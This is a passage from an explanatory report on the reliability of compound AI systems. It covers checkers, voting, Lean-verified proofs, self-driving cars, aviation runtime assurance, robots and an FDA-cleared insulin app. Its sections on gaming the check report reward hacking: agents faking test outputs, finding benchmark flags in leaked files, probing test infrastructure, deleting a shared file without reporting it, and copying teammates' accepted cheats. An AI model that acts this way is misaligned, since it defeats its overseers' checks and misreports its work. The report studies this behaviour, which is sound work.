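The 80% figure assumes that each retry is an independent chance to get the step right. Suppose instead that the model misunderstands one step in ten and repeats the same mistake on every attempt. The checker rejects the mistake nine times out of ten, but with unlimited retries it eventually accepts the mistake. Success over 20 steps then falls to 12%, the same as without a checker. A limit on retries helps because the system can then stop and ask a person.

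The calculation also assumes that the checker catches 90% of this particular model's errors. Developers often measure a checker on errors they have planted, which may be easier to spot. A checker that is a second copy of the model may also miss the kinds of mistakes the model makes. If a checker catches 90% of planted errors but only half of the model's own, the result falls from 80% to 34%. Adding another copy may not help. Two checkers reach the 98% in the table only if they miss different errors, and two that miss exactly the same errors do no better than one.

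### Sampling and voting

Many systems generate several complete answers instead of checking each step. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, five independent samples succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83.$$

This is roughly the improvement, from 30% to 80%, in Zaharia and colleagues' hypothetical programming contest. It again depends on the samples being independent. If a model averaged 30% because it always solved three problems in ten and never solved the rest, extra samples would add nothing. If it solved half the problems 60% of the time and never solved the other half, at least one of five samples would be correct 49% of the time.

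An imperfect checker limits how much repeated sampling can improve reliability. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and its checker passes every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. If the system submits the first of five samples that passes, it is right 73% of the time, wrong 17% of the time, and gives no answer the remaining 10%. Taking more samples would reduce the share without an answer, but only 81% of the accepted answers would still be right. On harder problems, where the model is right only 1% of the time, that figure falls to 9%, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Generating a million programs is therefore useful only with a very strict test.

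When no test exists, a system can take a vote among answers from several calls to the model. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues studied how the number of calls affects voting. They split a set of university-level physics questions into 53% that were easy for the model and 47% that were difficult. More calls improved the results on the easy questions and worsened them on the difficult ones. As a result, overall accuracy could rise and then fall as they added calls, or fall and then rise. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), a written version of the study, reports similar behaviour when a filter removes some answers before the vote.

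A vote selects the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers some two-choice questions correctly 85% of the time and others 40% of the time. With five votes, its accuracy rises to 97% on the first kind and falls to 32% on the second. If half the questions are of each kind, overall accuracy rises from 62.5% with one vote to about 65% with five, but falls to about 51% with 101. Chen and colleagues found that a developer can estimate the best number of calls from a small set of questions. Using that number raises average accuracy but doesn't identify which confident majorities are wrong.

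### The Lean proofs of November 2026

The strongest case for a checker comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Three days later, as Scott Aaronson reported that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both of these proofs have Lean versions. The result means that no one can calculate the permanent of a matrix with only polynomially many additions and multiplications.

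A proof of 17 million lines is just the kind of output that LeCun's formula rules out. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. Yet within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified this one as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they established:

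1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

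Claude, with Alpöge's guidance, supplied the argument, which no checker could have found. Human experts supplied the statement. Lean checked the proof, so people can believe it without trusting Claude or Alpöge and without anyone reading millions of lines. A better model would still need a checker, since its proofs might be even longer.

### Why a small checker can certify a huge proof

Checking a formal proof is mechanical, even though finding one takes creativity. Every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel applies these rules. It checks every step the same way, so a longer proof needs more computing time but no extra trust. It also doesn't matter how the author found the proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes of a proof that once the statement is correct, at least in theory, "only its existence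 matters".

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a sense of the scale. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. The statement, by contrast, fits in two lines. For every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

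where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function. A reader who trusts this statement, the definitions behind it, Lean's three standard axioms and at least one of the checkers does not need to trust anything else in the 61.6 gigabytes.

Checkers can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda, both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one expression, and in that position the proof used an expression that a week-old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied that part of the design.

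In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a Machine Logic post, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson is sceptical of second checkers. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through, and compares carrying a second checker to towing a spare car that also breaks down. De Moura, who created Lean, answers that it took two separate bugs to get past both programs, and that the nanoda bug had already been fixed in the current version. Both points are consistent with the two checkers having independent faults. Such faults rarely coincide by chance, but an AI that searches for a proof that passes can find a case where they do.

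Lean's developers responded with checkers that are themselves proved correct. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Because the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Breitner, who led this work, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

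### A correct check of the wrong statement

Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean mathematics, gives an example of how easily that statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass.

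A related gap appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to Xena's post, 290 results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorem in these papers, but someone who read "checked in Lean" on the cover could easily have assumed that it did.

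The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because Mathlib already contained its statement. Other theorems need much longer definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The part of a system that people have to trust is therefore small only when they can state briefly what they want.

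Translating an argument from ordinary language into a formal proof can also introduce errors. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the proof in the written paper. An AI system that translates an argument may change it until Lean accepts it. The resulting proof can still establish its own theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they rank as harder than the halting problem. That result concerns the worst case, and experts can still check a particular translation.

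### Where no complete checker exists

Software is the field most likely to follow mathematics. Engineers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but the work used to be too expensive for most projects. Langley reports that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. Langley expects language models to do much of this work. If they do, many more deterministic components could come with proofs, including some that limit what an AI system is allowed to do.

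Most clinical, legal and financial questions have no such specification. A program can confirm that a drug dose is below the maximum and that the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug, but not that the diagnosis is right. Even the patient's recovery may not confirm the diagnosis, since nobody sees what would have happened under another treatment. In law, software can find out whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted sentence, but judges disagree about whether a case supports an argument. A bank can check the sums in a loan application at once, but may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays.

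These partial checks are useful but limited. If half of an assistant's mistakes break a rule that a programmer can state, even flawless code will catch only that half. In the 20-step example, the success rate would then be 34%. To do better, developers need a second model or a human expert to judge the rest, and both will miss some mistakes.

Retrying also works only if the system can discard a failed attempt, and a hospital cannot take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. When an action cannot be undone, the check has to come before it, and the best response to a rejection may be to pass the case to a person. Such a system can be reliable on the cases it handles even if it handles only some of them, but its owner still has to pay people to handle the rest.

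### When models game the check

The calculations so far treat every wrong answer as an accidental error. A model can also produce an answer that passes the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test's inputs and prints the expected outputs. The checker's catch rate on ordinary errors is then irrelevant, because the model chose the answer because it would pass.

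*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, where agents have to break into a system and recover a hidden string of text, called a flag. The checker accepts only the exact flag, but an agent can also find it in a published solution or in the test's own files. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although for four models a prompt against cheating increased it. Some agents also switched from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

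Cheating distorts results most when the task is hard. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of its attempts and always gets away with it. If it honestly solves the problem on another 30% of attempts, about 86% of its passes are genuine, but if it does so on only 1%, that share falls to about 17%. Drawing many samples on a very hard problem and keeping whatever passes therefore tends to select cheats, unless the check is as hard to fool as the proof checker Lean.

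In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

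| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they are better evidence of how models differ than of how often agents cheat in daily use. The models differ very widely, so the same test suite could be a good safeguard for one model and a poor one for another. A company that swaps models to save money should measure again how well its checker works.

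### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many systems now use several agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether this makes their failures less independent, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

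Agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their submitted code. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If agents cheated independently at 7%, a team of 16 would contain about one cheater. With a shared record, that one accepted cheat can spread to nearly the whole team, and a majority vote would then choose the cheat.

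A cheat can lead agents who see it to cheat, even after a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who read it went on to cheat. The reviewer would probably have rejected most of those cheats too, so the main harm might have been wasted work. The result still contradicts the assumption behind retries, because an attempt is more likely to be a cheat when it follows a visible one.

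Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the following rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The choice of model mattered here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of Vaid's agents used the same model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments show that cheating can spread easily, but not how often it starts in commercial systems.

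Warnings worked much better when they came before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

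## What do self-driving cars, aircraft and robots show?

A coding agent can discard a failed attempt and start again, but a car cannot undo driving through a red light. Physical machines are therefore a harder test of whether to build a system from several components or from one network. Companies are building cars and robots both ways, and safety regulators keep records of the crashes.

### From a pipeline to one network

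The classic design for a self-driving car is a pipeline with four stages:

1. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist".
2. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed that obey the traffic rules and avoid the predicted objects.
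4. Control works out the steering, braking and acceleration that will keep the car on that path.

In an end-to-end design, one trained network maps sensor data to the controls, or to a path that a simple controller follows. Developers usually train it to imitate human drivers, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

A pipeline makes faults easier to find, but it can also lose information between stages. Both happened when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The perception software labeled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her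 path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The safety driver was not watching the road. Investigators could trace the fault because the stages had recorded their outputs, but a network that didn't pass fixed labels between stages would not have had this fault.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, made a similar argument for end-to-end training in October 2025. A car may have to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on many details of the scene, and engineers would struggle to list in advance everything that perception should pass to the planner. A network trained on perception and planning together can learn what to pass on.

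End-to-end networks have faults of their own. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes one. If the training video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, a network can learn to brake when it sees the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver braked for. It will look very accurate on recorded drives but fail on the road.

Imitation also suffers from a form of compounding error. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations that human drivers got into. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere a human driver would never have been, where the network has no examples to follow. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can then grow as fast as

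$$\varepsilon T^2,$$

so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the mistakes. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, met this problem in its *ChauffeurNet* research (2018). Its engineers found that imitating 30 million examples of driving was not enough, and had to add artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course and needed to recover.

### Which design drives better in tests?

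Early comparisons were misleading because researchers tested planners on recordings of human driving. In such a test, called open-loop, the software proposes a path, and researchers measure how far it is from the one the human driver took. The proposed path has no effect on what happens next. Zhai and colleagues showed the weakness of this test in 2023 with a small network that received only the car's recent movement and no camera input. Its paths were as close to the human driver's as those of leading end-to-end systems.

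Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a mostly rule-based planner. The competition was closed-loop, meaning that a simulator carried out the planner's decisions and the other cars reacted. The planner generated a few candidate paths along the lane, simulated each one, and chose the one with the best score for safety and progress. A year later, PLUTO, which learns by imitation, became the first learned planner reported to beat the rule-based one. PLUTO reached its best score with a final rule-based step that simulated the network's candidate paths and scored them again, so its win is not a clear case of absorption. Both planners also started from a correct list of the surrounding objects, so neither result tests whether to merge perception with planning.

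Some systems keep the stages but train them together. UniAD, which won the best-paper award at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, has separate modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning inside one network. The modules exchange learned vectors as well as labels, and the training signal from the planner reaches all of them. UniAD would count as a single model under Schiestle and Imbrie's test, but an engineer can still inspect its predictions for each object. Such designs therefore keep some of a pipeline's advantage in finding faults, but they are harder to test than a pipeline, because retraining to fix one module can change the others and developers then have to test everything again.

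### Waymo, Tesla and Wayve

Waymo has merged much of its old modular pipeline into a large model whose parts train together, as it described in December 2025. One part combines the sensor data, and another, a vision-language model trained with the help of Gemini, interprets rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The parts exchange learned vectors along with explicit objects and road features. A separate layer outside the model checks the proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo is still often called modular, in contrast to the end-to-end systems of Tesla and the London company Wayve, but that contrast was roughly true only a few years ago.

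Tesla moved further towards a single network. In early 2024, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a network trained on millions of video clips. Wayve has built its cars around one learned driving model since it started in 2017. It also trains world models to generate driving scenes for training and testing.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
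|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras, with radar and lidar in some cars |
| Detailed maps made in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Driving software | Jointly trained model with explicit objects, plus a separate check on the path | One network from video to controls | One learned driving model |
| Rides with no employee in the car | Paid service in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of 2025 | Some rides in Austin from January 2026 | None by the end of 2025 |
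| Driverless crash record | Detailed, over 56.7 million miles to January 2025 | Crash reports to the regulator, with the descriptions withheld | None |

Waymo has by far the best evidence. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than for human drivers. The gap was almost as large against people driving recent-model cars, so newer brakes and crash-avoidance features explain little of it.

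Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need far more driving to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the human one. With a human rate of $r = 1.09$ deaths per 100 million miles, the distance $n$ has to satisfy

$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

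That is almost five times the distance in Kusano and colleagues' study. After a large software change, it is also unclear whether the earlier miles still count as evidence about the system.

Tesla's record is much harder to interpret. The company publishes how far customers using Full Self-Driving drive between collisions, but they must watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake, so the figure measures the person and the software together. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and by early 2026 had covered too few miles for a useful crash rate. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using the software, including running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes.

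Waymo's extra components did not prevent every simple violation either. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after a software update that Waymo had expected to fix the problem. The company recalled its software in December. A programmer can easily write the rule, but to follow it the car must also recognise the bus, its lights and its stop sign.

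None of this shows that a compound design is safer than an end-to-end one. Waymo's cars also have lidar, detailed maps, remote staff who can give the cars guidance, and service areas that the company chose and studied in advance. Any of these could account for much of its lead. End-to-end designs can use lidar too. The prototype that Nissan built with Wayve's learned driving software in 2025 has 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. A fair comparison would test both kinds of software in the same cars, with the same sensors, on the same streets. No company has published one large enough to compare injury rates.

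### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers can put a complex function they cannot verify in control of an aircraft if they add a simple monitor that can hand control to a simple backup. This is called runtime assurance, and the industry standard ASTM F3269 describes how to do it. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, but not the complex function.

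Let $x$ be the state of the aircraft, such as its position and speed, and let $S$ be the set of safe states. Let $V$ be the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft in $S$ indefinitely. At each step the complex function proposes a command $u_c$, the backup proposes $u_b$, and $f(x, u)$ is the state that command $u$ would lead to. The monitor applies the rule

$$u = \begin{cases} u_c & \text{if } f(x, u_c) \in V \\ u_b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

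An aircraft that starts in $V$ never leaves it. The monitor accepts a command from the complex function only if the next state is in $V$. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup keeps the aircraft in $V$, by the definition of $V$. This holds however bad the complex function is, so the argument is useful for neural networks.

The US Air Force has used the same idea since 2014, with a human pilot as the function that nobody can verify. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the F-16 continuously compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. It has saved more than ten pilots, many of whom had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

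The proof depends on three things that are harder to guarantee on a road. First, the monitor must know the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The F-16 uses a map of terrain, which changes slowly, but a car has to detect a child behind a parked van, probably with a neural network. Second, the backup must always have a safe option. A car can usually stop, though stopping on a motorway or a railway crossing may be dangerous. Third, engineers need a short definition of "safe".

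Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed such a definition in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It includes a minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind. That car takes time $\rho$ to react, accelerates at $a$ or less until then, and afterwards brakes at $b$ or harder. The car in front has speed $v_f$ and brakes no harder than $B$. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ metres per second squared, the distance is about 43 metres. Ordinary code can enforce this rule exactly. But if perception misses the car in front, the code will apply the rule as if the road were empty.

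A monitor also has to meet a very strict target. US and European regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a neural network gives a dangerous command once every thousand hours, the monitor can miss at most one dangerous command in a million, assuming its misses are independent of the network's mistakes. That target is far stricter than the 90% catch rate in the 20-step example, and only simple, thoroughly analysed software has a realistic chance of meeting it.

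Regulators accept extensive automation when the software is conventional. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Garmin Autoland, which can choose an airport and land a small aircraft after a passenger presses a button. Regulators are much more cautious about trained networks. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI starts with lower-risk uses and distinguishes networks whose parameters stay fixed from systems that keep learning in flight. The European regulator's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists a crew or works alongside it, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers can use runtime assurance to argue their case to these agencies, but the aircraft as a whole must still be certified.

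### Robots driven by general language models

Robotics had its own version of the pipeline, in which developers wrote control code for each task or, later, trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In late 2026, general language models began to beat these specialised networks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across many benchmarks, and language models hold the first two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system in November could do 43% of the tasks reliably (in at least four out of five attempts), up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

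Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked inside a coding-agent harness and had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each time from a copy of those files.

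GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Its other 31 successes came from 70 episodes on the remaining seven tasks, which included chess, pouring water through a coffee dripper, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a washing machine and loading a dishwasher. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models together put five dishes in the rack. The models were best at tasks where working out the answer was a large part of the job, and worst at handling loose cloth and crockery.

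Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in that test. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

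*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared three arrangements for controlling a two-armed robot, to see how much of the control the language model should do itself. Toropov did the work for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations. In a test of picking out the right object, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose movements directly from camera images, while a classical control stack succeeded 30% of the time. When Astra could only select ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. The direct method cost about $5 per episode, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for the model's slow responses.

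Anthropic found nearly the opposite with other robots. Language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. None could control a humanoid without one. The difference probably comes from the robots' bodies and interfaces. An arm fixed to a bench stays still while the model thinks, whereas a humanoid falls over unless it corrects its balance many times a second. A trained controller also reacts to its sensors rather than just replaying a ready-made movement. On this evidence, language models can take over much of the seeing and deciding, but a separate component still has to keep the robot balanced, because even a model that chose better movements could be too slow to do so.

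### The Mercedes-Benz trial

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, Apollo 2 humanoids used the model on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

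Two trained models shared the work. Gemini Robotics ER (embodied reasoning) tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the ER version released in July is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. It takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, so it needs another component to move anything. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, was used only during development, to generate simulated training data and analyse failures.

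This is a compound system, but neither trained model is a symbolic solver or a hand-written planner. It fits Barnett's expectation that specialised parts would start as adapted copies of a general model. The split between the two models also resembles the one that worked for Anthropic, with a slower model following the task and a faster one moving the body.

It is tempting to set the 96% beside Astra's 61% and conclude that the two-part robot system is better. The tests have almost nothing in common:

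| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated rooms | Working production lines |
| Tasks | Ten, from chess to laundry | One, sorting metal brackets |
| Preparation | Five practice episodes per task | A model trained to control robots |
| Scenes | Room, lighting and layout changed every time | The same job at two plants |
| Attempts | 100 | Not disclosed |
| Success | 61% | 96% |

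Gemini Robotics 2.5 also does much worse on some other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates in Google's laboratory of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking a hanging mug down to a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on the toolbox and dustpan tasks. If Google had averaged results over a mixed set of tasks like the one Artificial Analysis uses, the figure would probably have been well below 96%.

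凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts affects how precise the 96% success rate is. With 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%, but with 960 in 1,000 it would be between about 95% and 97%. The meaning of the rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and errors are independent, a container of 20 brackets would be completely right only 44% of the time. A camera that checked each container could catch most of the errors for a worker to correct, but the plant would then need the worker as well as the robot.

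## What have regulators accepted so far?

In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker, also called UpDoc, describes it as the first cleared medical device with a patient-facing large language model. Ordinary software, not the language model, calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. Like the monitors in aviation, this design keeps the most dangerous decision in software that engineers can test thoroughly.

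### From a patient's message to an insulin dose

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day. A doctor usually starts with a low dose and adjusts it until the patient's morning blood glucose reaches a target. These adjustments often have to wait for clinic visits three to six months apart, but UpDoc can make them between visits.

According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the device consists of a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients, and a cloud application. The cloud application contains a conversation service, called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate clinical service. A message might pass through them as follows, with invented numbers:

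1. The doctor enters a plan in the portal. It covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about symptoms. Suppose the plan starts at 20 units a day and adds 2 units when the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL.
2. The patient tells the app, by voice or text, that this morning's glucose was 152 and that last night's dose was 20 units.
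3. The conversation service records a glucose reading of 152, a dose of 20 units and no symptoms.
4. The clinical service applies the doctor's plan. If the three readings average 150, the new dose is 22 units.
5. The conversation service gives the patient the new instruction, and the doctor can see the history in the portal.

The company describes further limits on the clinical service in a summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. One adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20% unless the doctor chooses otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the result may be a different dose or a lock. For any other symptom, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

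The FDA has not published how the conversation service turns speech into data. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, infers from UpDoc's patents that a language model fills in named fields, which the dosing rules then use (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). If so, the model is unlikely to invent a dose, but it could record the wrong facts.

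The 20% limit only partly protects against such errors. If the service kept recording normal readings as high ones, five 20% increases would raise a 20-unit dose to about 50 units, unless the dose reached the doctor's maximum first. A missed symptom could also be dangerous, because the system locks only if the conversation service records it. Patients can avoid some of this risk by connecting a glucose meter, which sends its readings directly.

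The model's task is also much easier than the calculation tasks in MedicalHarness, because a doctor chooses the rule in advance and the patient supplies the inputs.

### What evidence did the FDA review?

The FDA cleared UpDoc through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose from glucose readings and a clinician's instructions. A device with no predicate usually needs a different process, such as De Novo, which often requires more evidence.

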